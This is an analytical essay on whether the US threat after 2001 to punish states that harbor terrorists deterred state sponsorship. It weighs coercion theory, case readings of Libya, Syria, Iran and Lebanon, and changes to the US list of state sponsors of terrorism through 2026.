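# Did the Harboring Doctrine Deter State Sponsorship of Terrorism? The Evidence Since 2001

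## The threat to states that harbor terrorists, and how deterrence would show

The harboring doctrine, which the United States adopted in September 2001, holds states that harbor or support terrorists accountable along with the terrorists themselves. It followed the attacks of September 11, in which members of al-Qaida, a militant network led by Osama bin Laden, hijacked four airliners and killed nearly 3,000 people. Al-Qaida had its training camps in Afghanistan, where the Taliban, an Islamist movement that controlled most of the country, sheltered the network. The threat also extended to several other governments that had for years armed, paid or sheltered militant groups of their own, and American officials wanted them to stop. Whether the threat made them stop is still disputed, and the answer depends first on what the United States threatened to do, and to whom.

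### The wording

On the evening of the attacks, President George W. Bush promised in his *Address to the Nation on the Terrorist Attacks* (2001) to make "no distinction between the terrorists who committed these acts and those who harbor them." He named no state and made no demands. The sentence applied to whoever was already sheltering the perpetrators of that day's attacks, and a foreign government could not have learned from it how to avoid being targeted.

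Bush made the demands nine days later in his *Address Before a Joint Session of the Congress* (2001). He told the Taliban to deliver al-Qaida's leaders to the United States, hand over every other terrorist and their helpers, close the training camps permanently and let the United States inspect them. He also told them to release the foreigners they had imprisoned and protect journalists, diplomats and aid workers. The demands were "not open to negotiation or discussion", and if the Taliban refused, they would share the terrorists' fate. In one sentence, he warned the rest of the world that from that day the United States would regard "any nation that continues to harbor or support terrorism" as a hostile regime. He said that the United States would pursue such nations, but did not say what that meant.

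Max (2001) reported in *The 2,988 Words That Changed a Presidency*, a reconstruction of the drafting for the New York Times Magazine, that an earlier version lacked the word "continues" and covered any nation that "harbors or supports" terrorism. An official on the National Security Council asked about Syria. Adding "continues" gave Syria, as one official told Max, "another chance to straighten up and fly right." A state with a long record of sponsorship could therefore still escape the threat by changing its conduct.

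It was less clear whose terrorism counted. Bush said that the war would go on until every terrorist group "of global reach" was defeated, but his sentence about harboring had no such limit. Besides al-Qaida he named only two groups, one Egyptian and one Uzbek, and Max noted that Hezbollah, the Lebanese movement that Iran supports, never got into the text. The administration's early actions were milder than the speech. JCPA's *Draining the Swamp of Terror* (2001), a brief from a Jerusalem research centre that wanted a wider campaign, complained in October that the White House had left groups backed by Syria or Iran off a list of organisations whose assets it meant to freeze. Washington also had not opposed Syria's nomination to the UN Security Council. The brief is advocacy, but it rests on public acts, which suggest that in the first weeks the threat had real force against only one government.

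The White House's *National Strategy for Combating Terrorism* (February 2003) set out the threat more fully. It compared states that choose to harbor terrorists to "accomplices who provide shelter for criminals". Seven states were on the official American list of sponsors at the time: Iran, Iraq, Syria, Libya, Cuba, North Korea and Sudan. The strategy also sorted governments by their willingness and ability to fight terrorism. Washington would work with the willing and able, strengthen the weak but willing, use diplomacy and targeted aid with the reluctant, and compel the unwilling. The strategy offered states incentives to end sponsorship and promised to remove any state from the list that took the necessary steps.

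The text is ambiguous, though, about how the United States would treat states that had supported terrorism in the past. The White House wrote, "A checkered past does not foreclose future membership in the coalition against terrorism." One page earlier, it had written that the United States "has a long memory" and would hold terrorists and those who harbor them accountable for past crimes. The leaders of Libya and Sudan had reason to wonder whether they would be accepted into the coalition or punished for their past.

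### Sponsors, bystanders and governments too weak to act

State sponsorship means a government deliberately giving a militant group money, arms, training, intelligence or refuge. Iran's relationship with Hezbollah is the standard example. Byman (2008), in *The Changing Nature of State Sponsorship of Terrorism*, described the two as working closely together on decisions inside Lebanon and especially on operations abroad, though Hezbollah kept its own agenda. Schweitzer and Shapira, in *Iran's Involvement in the International Terrorism Arena*, rank state involvement from lowest to highest: ideological instruction, money, weapons and military training, operational aid such as forged papers or a haven after an attack, and initiating and directing attacks. A government under threat can therefore reduce its involvement without ending it, for example by no longer directing attacks but still paying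 the group.

A government practises passive sponsorship when it deliberately fails to stop a group from raising money, recruiting or operating on its territory. Syria did this shortly after the 2003 American invasion of Iraq, when, according to Byman, it let jihadists and former members of Iraq's ruling party organise in Syria.

Incapacity differs from passive sponsorship in that the government is unable to act against a group. The Lebanese army, for instance, is in Byman's judgment too weak to clamp down on Hezbollah. Byman counts incapacity as passive sponsorship, although he defines passive sponsorship as deliberate inaction. The distinction matters for judging a threat, because a threat may persuade a government to act but will not make it able to. Outsiders find it hard to tell the two apart, and a government that lets a group operate can exploit this by pleading ignorance or weakness.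 Byman contrasts Yemen, which deliberately looked away, with Jordan, where cells existed despite a fierce campaign against them. Parts of a government may also maintain ties to a group without the leaders' knowledge, or while the leaders deliberately avoid finding out.

### Preventing, reversing and overthrowing

Deterrence means using threats to persuade a state not to begin an act. Compellence means using threats to persuade it to stop or reverse something it is already doing. It is usually called coercive diplomacy when the threats or limited force accompany negotiation and stay short of war. Discussions of the harboring doctrine tend to call all of this "deterrence." But the seven states on the 2003 list were already designated as sponsors, and Washington mostly wanted them to reverse what they were doing. Deterrence in the strict sense concerned governments that might have begun supporting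 a militant group after 2001 but did not.

Removing a regime by force is neither deterrence nor compellence, because both work by influencing a government's decision, and an invasion takes that decision away. The Taliban received a specific demand backed by a specific penalty, refused it, and lost power within months. Al-Qaida lost its host because of the war, after the threat had failed. If overthrowing a sponsor counted as a success for deterrence, the doctrine could never fail as long as the United States won the wars that followed its failed threats.

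Overthrowing one government can still affect deterrence if another government sees it and reconsiders its own risks, but the evidence for that has to come from the second government. The lesson that government draws may also be the wrong one from Washington's point of view. In *The Art of Coercion*, Pauly (2025) recalls that when the United States invaded Iraq, someone asked a senior Bush administration official what Iran should learn from the war, and he replied, "Take a number." Iran could infer that its turn might come, but not what to do about it.

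### When a host complies

The official left out assurance, a believable promise that a state which complies will not be punished anyway. Thomas Schelling, the economist who founded the modern theory of coercion, argued that pain coerces only if the target can avoid it by giving in. Pauly builds on this with a simple decision tree, in which the target compares what will follow if it defies the threat with what will follow if it concedes.

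A little algebra makes the comparison exact. Take a host state, that is, one on whose territory a militant group already operates. If the host carries on, it keeps a group worth B to it and runs a chance p1 of a punishment that costs it C. Its expected result is B − p1 × C. If it complies, it pays K, the cost of breaking with the group (reprisals, for example, or anger among the group's supporters at home), and still runs some chance p0 of the same punishment. That comes to −K − p0 × C. Complying is the better choice when

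(p1 − p0) × C > B + K

The left side of this compliance condition is the punishment the host can expect to avoid by giving in. It depends on the difference between the two probabilities, so if they are equal, even a terrifying threat has no coercive value.

The numbers below are invented and serve only to show how the condition behaves. In every row C = 100 and K = 8.

| Situation | p1 | p0 | B | Punishment avoided | B + K | Host complies? |
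|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credible threat, good assurance | 0.30 | 0.05 | 10 | 25 | 18 | Yes |
| Same threat, poor assurance | 0.30 | 0.20 | 10 | 10 | 18 | No |
| Stronger threat that also damages assurance | 0.40 | 0.25 | 10 | 15 | 18 | No |
| Host now values the group as protection | 0.30 | 0.05 | 20 | 25 | 28 | No |

The threat is the same in the first two rows. In the second, the host thinks it four times as likely that it will be punished even if it complies, and this alone reverses its choice. With these figures, the choice changes at p0 = 0.12.

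The third row shows what Pauly calls the assurance dilemma, in which steps that make a threat more credible tend to make the promise of restraint less credible. An army on the border raises p1, but it also raises p0 because it can attack a state that has complied. The problem is worst for strong countries. The article *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* traces belief in assurances to the coercer's power and its reputation for restraint.

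Pauly gives three further reasons why a target may expect punishment whether or not it complies. First, the coercer may have other demands. South Africa's apartheid government expected no relief from sanctions if it yielded on its nuclear programme while the demand to end apartheid stood. Second, there may be several coercers, and a bargain with one does not bind the others. Third, a concession may reveal misdeeds the coercer had not known about and lead to new threats. In Iraq in the 1990s, Saddam Hussein concluded that he could "have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors", which means he believed p0 was equal to p1.

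Assurance need not be perfect, as Pauly also stresses, because targets will accept a larger risk of betrayal to escape a worse punishment. The same is true under the condition here: raising the punishment in the second row from 100 to 200 brings the avoided loss to 20, so the host now complies.

The fourth row concerns B, which the threat itself can raise. Schweitzer and Shapira observe that states often turn to terrorist groups when they have few conventional military options. If such a state hears that an invasion may be coming, it has one more reason to keep a militia that can hit back. The threat therefore adds to both sides of the inequality, and which side it adds more to will differ from host to host.

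Deterrence proper is easier than compellence on this account, because K drops out for a state that has never supported a group and so has no ties to break. If p1 is 0.30 and p0 is 0.15, the avoided punishment is 15. That is enough to keep a state from starting sponsorship worth 10 to it, but too little to make an existing sponsor give up sponsorship of the same value, because its total loss, including K, would be 18. The condition assumes that the host can comply. If a government is too weak to act against the group, no value of C will make it act.

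### Why the effect is hard to see

Nobody can observe these quantities for a real government. Observers have only a record of its conduct, and four problems make it hard to tell from that record whether the government was deterred.

If a government considered arming a militant group in 2002 and dropped the idea for fear of American bombing, there would be no attack, shipment or training camp to count. Its record would look the same as that of a government that never considered the idea. The absence of such acts therefore neither supports nor refutes the claim that the threat deterred states.

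Counts of state sponsorship also miss covert support. Schweitzer and Shapira list plausible deniability among the attractions of working through terrorist groups, because a state can send a violent message without openly answering for it. A threat against sponsors gives them more reason to hide their support. Part of any recorded fall in sponsorship after 2001 may therefore reflect support that was better hidden, and the figures alone cannot show how much.

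Selection also affects the evidence, because governments aim explicit threats at states that have not already given way. According to the White House, by 2003 years of diplomatic and economic isolation had persuaded some governments to curtail or abandon support for terrorism. The seven states on the list were the ones Washington still regarded as sponsors, and one would expect such hard cases to resist. Coercion generally has a low success rate. Pauly collects counts that put the rate for American threats at 18, 29 or 31 percent, depending on the method, and *Strategies of Coercion are Effective* (Borghard 2021) likewise found that coercion fails more often than not. Because these figures describe mostly stubborn targets, they are compatible with a strong effect on states that never needed an explicit warning, but they do not prove there was one.

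The last difficulty is that many pressures acted on sponsors at once. Bush promised to use diplomacy, intelligence, law enforcement, financial influence and war together. Security Council Resolution 1373 obliged all states to freeze terrorist funds and deny terrorists safe haven. Sanctions on several sponsors were older than the doctrine and stayed in force, and the 2003 strategy added rewards. The White House wrote that the collapse of the Soviet Union, which had backed both terrorist groups and some of their sponsors, had sped up a decline in sponsorship already under way. A state that cut its support in 2003 was responding to some mix of these, and the threat of force may have been a large part of it or a negligible one.

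### What would count as evidence

Whether the threat deterred a state depends on whether the state would have done the same without it. Pauly says all coercion raises this kind of counterfactual question. No single observation can answer it, but four kinds of evidence are relevant.

- **Timing.** A change of conduct that the threat caused should come after the threat, and reasonably soon after. If a government had begun to drop its militant clients in the 1990s, the doctrine can at most have finished the job. Pauly applies this test to Iran's nuclear programme and finds that Tehran came to the negotiating table only after the period in which an Israeli attack was a credible prospect had passed, which is awkward for anyone who thinks the threat brought it there.
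- **Differences between threatened and unthreatened states.** Support should have fallen further where the danger of punishment was greater. Bush addressed every nation, so no group of states stood wholly outside the threat, but the danger was plainly not the same for a listed sponsor as for an American ally. If both cut support equally, some common cause is the likelier explanation.
- **Response to changes in credibility.** When American force looked more likely, sponsors should have pulled back, and when it looked less likely some of them should have drifted back to old habits. A state that stays out of the business after the danger has passed probably had other reasons for leaving. This test has a trap in it. An event that makes punishment for defiance more likely may make punishment after compliance more likely too, and then a frightened host will ask for guarantees before it changes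 anything.
- **Leaders' own reasons.** What rulers told their advisers in private is worth more than what they told the press, since few like to admit that they gave in, and the officials who made the threats like to take credit.

Private records of this kind are rare. Iraq's are available because American forces captured Saddam's documents and tape recordings after the 2003 invasion. Defenders of the doctrine cite Libya most readily, but nobody knows what happened to its official archives after the 2011 civil war, and inside accounts of the bargain come largely from the recollections of American and British participants.

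## Four readings of what the threat achieved

Private records are scarce, so people who disagree about the harboring doctrine mostly argue over the same public events, which they read in four ways. The deterrence reading is that the threat caused states to cut their support for militant groups. The other-causes reading is that any fall in support happened for reasons unrelated to the threat. The conditional reading is that the threat worked only when Washington asked for something limited and the state was able to comply and believed that doing so would spare it. The backfire reading is that the threat gave some states more reason to support militants. Few writers hold only one of these views. Byman supplies material for all four, because he thinks that sponsors with different motives respond differently to pressure.

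### The deterrence reading

President Bush made the simplest version of the claim in his first debate with John Kerry, his Democratic opponent in the 2004 election. He said Libya, which was dismantling its weapons programmes, had understood that "America and others will enforce doctrine." Vice President Dick Cheney told voters that Muammar Qaddafi, Libya's ruler, had watched the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq and offered up his weapons five days after American soldiers captured Saddam Hussein. Pauly quotes both men in *They Will Laugh at Us*, the Libya chapter of *The Art of Coercion*.

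Their argument is that other rulers saw the United States overthrow two governments in two years and learned that it was willing to do so. In terms of the compliance condition, this would have raised p1, the chance of punishment for carrying on, for every sponsor at once, without Washington having to threaten each one separately. But Bush and Cheney were talking about nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, so their claims apply to the harboring doctrine only by analogy. If fear of invasion could make Qaddafi surrender a nuclear programme, it ought to have made him and others surrender their militant clients too.

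Trager and Zagorcheva made a more careful case in *Deterring Terrorism*, a 2006 article in *International Security*. They argued against the common belief that threats cannot deter terrorists because terrorists seem irrational, willing to die and hard to find. The Bush administration largely shared that belief. Its 2002 National Security Strategy dismissed traditional deterrence against terrorists, and its 2003 counterterrorism strategy discussed deterrence at length only for state sponsors.

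Trager and Zagorcheva define a deterrence strategy as a threat combined with an offer, open or implied, of something better if the adversary refrains. Such a strategy works on much the same terms as the compliance condition, provided that the adversary understands the threat and weighs costs and benefits at least to some extent. No such bargain exists if the two sides want exactly opposite things, but Trager and Zagorcheva think this is rare.

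Trager and Zagorcheva next distinguish the people who make terrorism possible. A large attack takes leaders, financiers, suppliers and preachers as well as the men who carry it out, and these people differ in motivation, by which Trager and Zagorcheva mean how much someone values political goals over things like life, liberty and property. A suicide bomber may care only about the cause, while a financier often has a comfortable life to protect. Deterring the financier can stop the attack even if nothing would deter the bomber.

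They then divide the attack into stages. Mohammed Atta, who led the September 11 hijackers, began planning and recruiting in Hamburg as early as 1996, and the group spent five years arranging money, visas and flying lessons. At each stage, a participant will stop if the expected punishment exceeds the value of a successful attack multiplied by its chance of success. Suppose, with invented numbers, that success is worth 100 to a supporter. At the outset he gives the plot one chance in ten, so an expected punishment of more than 10 will stop him. Once the hijackers can fly and the chance has risen to one in two, the expected punishment must be more than 50. Threats should therefore target early and visible steps. The harboring doctrine fits this advice well because hosting a training camp is an early and visible step.

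Trager and Zagorcheva treat state sponsors as one more part of the system. They write that many observers regard sponsors as less motivated than the terrorists and easier to find, which makes them good targets for a threat. Other scholars object that a failing state may be desperate enough to sell its help. Trager and Zagorcheva answer that a powerful victim will probably retaliate in proportion to the attack, so even a desperate or well-armed sponsor has to hold back from supporting the largest attacks. They concede that capable sponsors may continue to support smaller ones.

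This is a much narrower claim than Bush's. A government could arm guerrillas for years and still count as deterred if it took no part in an attack on the scale of September 11. Trager and Zagorcheva also argue from logic rather than from the record of particular sponsors. Their case study is the Moro Islamic Liberation Front, a rebel movement in the southern Philippines. They recommend granting some of its local demands and threatening to withdraw the concessions if it works with al-Qaida. The case may show that a threat can split one militant group from another, but it does not show whether threats deter governments.

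Byman offers some support for this. He believes that threats against sponsors with strategic motives mainly limit what those sponsors do and seldom make them give up sponsorship. He thinks Iran could have armed Iraqi militias more heavily and directed more of their attacks at American troops. But he also says Iran's support for terrorism had fallen since the mid-1990s, when its leaders began to fear comprehensive sanctions and wide diplomatic backing for military strikes. If so, the threat that restrained Iran predated the harboring doctrine.

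### The other-causes reading

Many of the most active state sponsors in earlier decades wanted to export a revolution. Byman names Cuba, Libya in Qaddafi's early years, Iran under Ayatollah Khomeini, Sudan in the mid-1990s and Afghanistan under the Taliban. By 2008 he thought hardly any such governments were left. Ideology still mattered in Iran and in Venezuela under Hugo Chavez, but far less than it had to the older revolutionaries.

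Revolutionary governments make unusually dangerous sponsors. They back groups of little strategic use to them, as Qaddafi did when he began helping the Provisional Irish Republican Army because he considered it anti-imperialist. They also put fewer limits on their clients, who are then more likely to kill on a large scale. As a government's ideology fades, it tends to back fewer groups and control them more tightly, and it may do this without any new threat from abroad.

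The failure of earlier threats strengthens the case. Sanctions, military strikes and attempts to overthrow revolutionary regimes did not stop them from backing militants. Libya and Sudan later yielded to pressure, but Byman argues that both governments first had to become more pragmatic, and that the same pressure would have failed when they were new to sponsorship. He adds that rulers usually fear their rivals at home more than their enemies abroad. In Byman's view, Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, could have survived the loss of American aid if he had support at home, but losing the Islamist parties' support might have brought him down.

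*State-Sponsored Terrorism* (Collins 2014) divides state sponsorship into three phases: a peak in the 1970s and 1980s, an intermediate phase from 1990 to 2001, and a low phase since then. Over that time, both the number of sponsors and the intensity of their help fell steadily. The decline was already ten years old when Bush first made the threat in September 2001, so the threat cannot have started it. But the low phase begins in 2001, and the dates alone don't show whether the doctrine made support fall faster than it would have anyway.

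The other-causes reading is weaker at explaining why the ideology faded. Byman says that sponsorship hurt revolutionary regimes and often ruined the rest of their foreign policy. If years of isolation wore down their zeal, coercion helped end their sponsorship, but it was the coercion of the 1980s and 1990s. A slow loss of zeal also cannot explain why a government changed course in a particular month. Explaining the timing requires looking at what was happening to the government then.

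### The conditional reading

Robert Art and Patrick Cronin, who edited *The United States and Coercive Diplomacy* (2003), calculated that American coercive diplomacy succeeded in 32 percent of cases, similar to the low rates that Pauly collects. The figure covers the case studies in their volume and earlier ones by the political scientist Alexander George. Because scholars chose which cases to study, it may not hold for American threats in general. But the United States was militarily stronger than its target in every case, as Jentleson and Whytock point out in *Who "Won" Libya?*, so superior force cannot explain why some attempts succeeded and others failed.

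Jentleson and Whytock, writing in the same issue of International Security as Trager and Zagorcheva, propose three criteria for a strategy that works.

- **Proportionality** means that the demand fits the means. The more a coercer asks for, the more it costs the target to comply, and the larger the threats and rewards have to be. Because coercive diplomacy stops short of war, its means are limited and its demands have to be limited too. It is hard enough to make a government stop or undo a policy. Jentleson and Whytock consider it a different order of difficulty to demand that the government itself should go.
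- **Reciprocity** means that both sides understand which reward goes with which concession. The target must not think that it can have the reward for nothing, and it must not doubt that the reward will come. A coercer can go wrong by offering too little too late or too much too soon.
- **Coercive credibility** means that the target believes refusal will have consequences. These may be economic as well as military.

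A strategy is more likely to meet the criteria if other major powers support it and opposition at home is weak. Politics inside the target state also matters a great deal, because powerful groups there may pass outside pressure on to the ruler or shield him from it. Jentleson and Whytock use this scheme to explain why American pressure on Libya failed under Ronald Reagan, had mixed results from 1989 to 1998 and succeeded by 2003.

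Pauly separates two reasons why a target may defy a threat it believes. After American aircraft bombed Libya in 1986, Qaddafi took the threat seriously but concluded that Washington wanted him gone. No concession on his nuclear programme could satisfy that demand, so he moved the programme further underground. By Pauly's account, the United States had dropped the aim of overthrowing him by 1998, but Libya held out for five more years because it did not believe that giving in would prevent punishment. Pauly rates the American threat as equally credible and severe in March and December 2003. Libya gave up its nuclear programme only in December, when Pauly's rating of the assurance against punishment had changed. These ratings cover only nuclear concessions, not Libya's support for terrorism, which had a separate history.

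A host that accepts the bargain must also be able to carry it out. *Wendy Pearlman and Boaz Atzili, Triadic Coercion* is an interview about Pearlman and Atzili's 2018 book on what they call triadic coercion, in which a state threatens or punishes a host state to make it act against a group on its territory. The project grew out of Israel's 2006 war in Lebanon. They wondered why Israel expected that bombing a famously weak state would make it stop a strong militia.

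To find out when the strategy works, they studied Israel's use of it from 1949 onwards against every neighbour: Egypt, Jordan, Syria, Lebanon and the Palestinian Authority. They examined Israeli military doctrine and decisions, the regimes Israel struck, and those regimes' dealings with the armed groups they hosted. They then briefly tested the argument on India's conflict with Pakistan over Kashmiri separatists and Turkey's conflict with Iraq, Syria and Iran over the Kurdistan Workers' Party.

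They find that triadic coercion can succeed only against a regime with a minimum level of strength, contrary to the usual assumption that a coercer should want a weak opponent. The regime's leaders must be united enough to treat avoiding the next attack as a national interest. They need police and soldiers who can control the group, and enough authority at home to survive an unpopular crackdown.

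Egypt provides the clearest comparison. In the early 1950s Palestinians crossed from Egyptian-held territory to attack Israel, and Israel retaliated against the Egyptian state. King Farouk and the officers who overthrew him both wanted to stop the raids, but neither government had the police or the authority in Gaza to do so. After the Suez War of 1956 Gamal Abdel Nasser's regime was much stronger, and Egypt did prevent attacks from its territory. But Pearlman and Atzili themselves say that the war also showed Nasser how powerful Israel was and gave him more reason to avoid another fight. Because Egypt's ability to stop the raids and its fear of Israel grew together, this case alone cannot show which made the difference.

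In Syria, the regime's weakness led to the sponsorship in the first place. Pearlman (2019) explains in *Wendy Pearlman and Boaz Atzili's "Triadic Coercion"* that after the Baath Party took power in 1963, rival factions in the regime competed by giving Palestinian guerrillas help and freedom of action. Israel struck Syria hard and demanded that it take responsibility for the border, but the strikes failed because of the same factional divisions.

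In 2006 the Israeli leadership hardly considered whether the Lebanese government was able to stop Hezbollah. When a minister asked whether it could do so even if it wanted to, the chief of staff, Dan Halutz, reportedly answered, "That is not my business." Pearlman and Atzili compare the 165 Israelis who died in the war with the average of four a year that Hezbollah killed in the six years before it. At that rate, Hezbollah would have taken about forty years to kill as many, though Pearlman and Atzili admit the rate might not have held.

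These results do not transfer directly to the United States after 2001. Israel repeatedly bombed its neighbours over raids across a shared border, whereas Washington mostly threatened distant governments, often over less specific conduct. An article on Good Authority, a political science website, lists clear red lines as another requirement of triadic coercion, and Bush had left it unclear whose terrorism counted. Even a strong regime may not comply, because it may want the group to carry on.

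The conditional reading therefore requires several conditions to hold at once, which makes it hard to refute. Its proponents can say that a condition was missing whenever a threat fails and that all of them must have been met whenever one succeeds. Evidence supports this reading only if researchers can establish, independently of the target's response, what the target had been promised and what it was able to do.

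### The backfire reading

A militant group becomes more valuable to a government that expects an attack, and Byman lists deterrence among the reasons states sponsor militants. His most direct example is Syria, which let insurgents organise and some of their leaders live on its soil after the invasion of Iraq. As long as the war kept the American army occupied and taking casualties, Washington was less likely to try to overthrow the Syrian government too.

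Syria at first worked closely with Washington against al-Qaida after September 11, partly because it feared jihadists and partly because it hoped for better relations. Washington's general policy towards Syria did not change, and according to Byman this rebuff led Damascus to let fighters cross into Iraq. On this account, the threat made Syria support groups that it had been fighting.

Several older cases show a similar pattern. Libya greatly increased its help to the Provisional IRA after Britain backed the 1986 American air strikes on Libya. Pressure on the Taliban confirmed their belief that foreign governments were hostile and drove them closer to the terrorists they sheltered. Byman concludes that military strikes short of regime change often lead a state to increase its backing for terrorism and can strengthen its hold on power at home.

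Trager and Zagorcheva defend deterrence but accept part of this reasoning. They argue that when a state uses force against a local militant group, it gives that group a reason to ally with more dangerous ones. They also recall a Cold War version of the assurance dilemma, in which new weapons meant to deter an attack could tempt the other side to strike first.

The claim that the American threat increased support for militants in Iraq is harder to prove. Several of Iraq's neighbours sought clients among its armed groups, which Byman attributes less to the invasion than to the American failure to secure the country afterwards. A state that did not fear Washington might also have wanted armed allies in a collapsing neighbouring country. Syria also had domestic reasons to support the Sunni insurgents, who were popular with its public. Separating fear from opportunity would require comparing the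 neighbours that Washington threatened with those it did not.

### What each reading predicts, and where the four part

The readings lead to different expectations about when support should have changed, in which states, and in what form.

| Reading | When support changes | Which states change most | What kind of support changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | It falls soon after September 2001 and again after the invasion of Iraq, then creeps back as the occupation ties American forces down | The sponsors most exposed to American force | Help with large attacks falls first; small-scale and deniable help falls least |
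| Other-causes | It falls before 2001 and no faster afterwards, or falls after a shock at home | Governments that have lost their revolutionary aims or face militants of their own | Help for distant causes falls first; help against a rival neighbour falls last |
| Conditional | It falls after a limited demand and a believable promise, perhaps years after the threat | Cohesive governments that control their territory and security services | The particular acts that Washington names and offers something for |
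| Backfire | It rises when an attack looks likeliest and eases when the danger passes | States that think they are next and can reach American troops | Arms, transit and refuge for groups fighting those troops |

Analysts disagree first about whether state support for terrorism fell at all. Those who credit deterrence and those who credit other causes agree that it did, but disagree about why. Byman doubts that the official list of sponsors can settle this, because it kept dormant sponsors such as Cuba and left out active ones such as Pakistan. The answer also depends on what is measured. Collins finds the number of sponsors at its lowest since 2001 but the potential danger at its highest, because some of them might acquire nuclear technology.

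Libya is used as evidence for each of the first three readings. Jentleson and Whytock record that even American officials disagreed about why it disarmed. Cheney credited the wars, but Richard Armitage, then deputy secretary of state, said that Saddam's capture had nothing to do with Qaddafi's decision. Martin Indyk, who had led secret talks with Libya in 1999 and 2000, maintained that Libyan disarmament had not required a war in Iraq. Libya's prime minister said that his government had studied its own national interest. The dispute is over how far Libya had moved before 2003 and what it was still waiting for. The backfire reading fits Libya worst, since a government with good reason to fear an attack gave up weapons that might have deterred one.

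Iran's refusal to yield is compatible with every reading. Iran may have stopped fearing an invasion once the American army was stuck in Iraq. It may have had strategic reasons for keeping its clients that outside pressure could not change, or it may have expected punishment whatever it did. The threat may also have made the clients more valuable to it. The timing of increases in Iranian support might distinguish between these explanations, as might what Washington offered Tehran in return for ending that support.

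The four readings also differ over partial compliance. Some governments hedged after 2001, acting against some militant groups while keeping others in reserve. A hedging state was still a hostile regime under the wording of Bush's speech to Congress, because it continued to support terrorism. Trager and Zagorcheva would count it as partly deterred if it kept the groups it supported out of the largest attacks. Byman wants Washington to reward partial improvement, which he thinks is the most that several governments will ever offer.

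The same campaign can count as a success or a failure depending on the standard used. In 1996 Israel bombarded Lebanon to try to break Hezbollah, and about 400,000 people fled north. Rockets continued to hit northern Israel throughout the operation. The fighting ended with an agreement: Hezbollah promised not to attack targets inside Israel, and Israel and its Lebanese allies promised not to attack Lebanese civilians. Trager and Zagorcheva treat this as partial deterrence and report that the limits had generally held in the ten years before their article. *Re-conceptualizing triangular coercion in International Relations* (2023) classes Israel's attempts in the 1990s to make Lebanon rein in Hezbollah as failures. Both judgments are reasonable, because Hezbollah limited where it fought but the Lebanese government never brought it under control.

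## Did state support for militant groups fall after 2001?

The deterrence and other-causes readings both assume that state support for militant groups fell after 2001, but whether it did depends on how support is measured. The US list of state sponsors of terrorism has shrunk from seven governments to three since the attacks, but a change of conduct towards terrorist groups can explain at most two of the removals. In civil wars, outside states backed very few rebel groups in the years after 2001. However, that evidence ends in 2009, and the published trends for later years combine support for rebels with support for governments.

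### The American list

The US Secretary of State lists a government for repeatedly supporting acts of international terrorism. According to the Congressional Research Service's *State Sponsors of Acts of International Terrorism* (2021), the United States then stops most aid and arms exports to the country, restricts other trade, and opposes loans to it from institutions such as the World Bank. None of these penalties is military, and the main ones are older than the harboring doctrine. A state could therefore want to leave the list to escape sanctions, even if it had little fear of an invasion.

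A chart by Morton (2017), in *State Sponsors of Terrorism*, shows when each government was added to the US list of state sponsors. Iraq, Libya, South Yemen and Syria were the first, in 1979, followed by Cuba in 1982, Iran in 1984, North Korea in 1988 and Sudan in 1993. Iraq was removed in 1982 and added again in 1990, the year South Yemen left the list because it had merged with North Yemen. The seven governments on the list in 1993 were still on it in September 2001. Afghanistan was not on it, although the Taliban were sheltering al-Qaida.

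| Date | Change | Stated reason or occasion | States left on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Iraq off | American forces had overthrown Saddam Hussein's government in 2003 | 6 |
| May 2006 | Libya off | Better relations after Libya gave up its weapons programmes | 5 |
| October 2008 | North Korea off | Part of multinational talks on dismantling its nuclear weapons programme | 4 |
| May 2015 | Cuba off | A review that President Barack Obama announced as he restored diplomatic relations | 3 |
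| November 2017 | North Korea back on | A State Department finding that Congress had demanded | 4 |
| December 2020 | Sudan off | Long negotiations over civil conflict, human rights and terrorism | 3 |
| January 2021 | Cuba back on | Safe harbor for terrorists | 4 |
| August 2026 | Syria off | The new government's steps against militant groups after the fall of Bashar al-Assad | 3 |

The US list of state sponsors of terrorism shrank from seven countries to three after six removals and two relistings, leaving Cuba, Iran and North Korea.

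Iraq left the list of state sponsors because the United States overthrew its government. It had stayed on the list from the first announcement of the threat until the invasion eighteen months later, so the threat had not changed Saddam Hussein's conduct enough to satisfy Washington. The war ended his regime's sponsorship, but by 2008, Byman writes, parts of Iraq were a haven for terrorist groups because the new government could not control them. The Kurdistan Workers' Party, which fights Turkey, operated in Iraqi Kurdistan, where the Kurdish authorities at least tolerated it.

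Syria's removal also followed the fall of a government, this time without an American invasion. Syria had been on the list since 1979 and was still on it when Assad lost power in December 2024. The American secretary of state, Marco Rubio (2026), in *Rescission of Syria’s Designation as a State Sponsor of Terrorism*, credited the new government with joining the coalition against the Islamic State and disrupting the networks of the Islamic State, al-Qaida, Hezbollah and groups aligned with Iran. He also wanted to open Syria to private investment. In a July letter on the website of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee (2026), members of Congress had similarly argued that the legal grounds for the listing no longer applied and that it stood in the way of Syria's recovery. The new president, Ahmed al-Sharaa, had led an armed group that the United States designated as terrorist. Güngör (2026),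 in *US removes Syria from state sponsor of terrorism list*, reported that Washington lifted that designation on the same day it removed Syria from the list.

North Korea left the list as part of a deal over nuclear weapons. Byman judges that by 2008 both North Korea and Cuba had done almost nothing in international terrorism for years, so the removal did not reflect any recent improvement. Relisting came up again in 2014, when the Obama administration blamed North Korea for a cyberattack on Sony Pictures. In 2017 Congress ordered the State Department to say whether the country met the criteria. The department missed the deadline, then relisted North Korea that November.

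Cuba's place on the US list of state sponsors of terrorism has changed with American administrations. Obama took Cuba off the list, and Donald Trump's first administration put it back days before leaving office. JURIST's *US State Department returns Cuba to list of state sponsors of terrorism* (2021) quotes the official charge of "granting safe harbor to terrorists". The charge uses the language of the harboring doctrine, but the complaint was at least partly an old one. Before Obama announced the removal in 2015, a House member had introduced a resolution demanding the return of fugitives in Cuba, whom Americans believed to number more than 70.

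In January 2025 President Joe Biden moved to reverse that decision, certifying that Cuba had given no support to international terrorism in the previous six months (Biden 2025, *Certification of Rescission of Cuba's Designation as a State Sponsor of Terrorism*). The move was part of a deal to free prisoners, according to *Biden to lift Cuba’s state sponsor of terrorism designation* (Madhani, Long and colleagues 2025). Trump revoked the certification on returning to office, and Cuba stayed on the list. Nothing suggests that Cuban conduct changed between the two decisions.

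Libya and Sudan are the only countries whose removal from the list of state sponsors of terrorism might be explained by a change of conduct. Sudan's case shows how slowly the list is updated to reflect such a change. The State Department called Sudan a "strong partner in the War on Terror" in 2007 but did not take it off the list until 2020. By 2018 the department's conditions for removal included respect for human rights and religious freedom.

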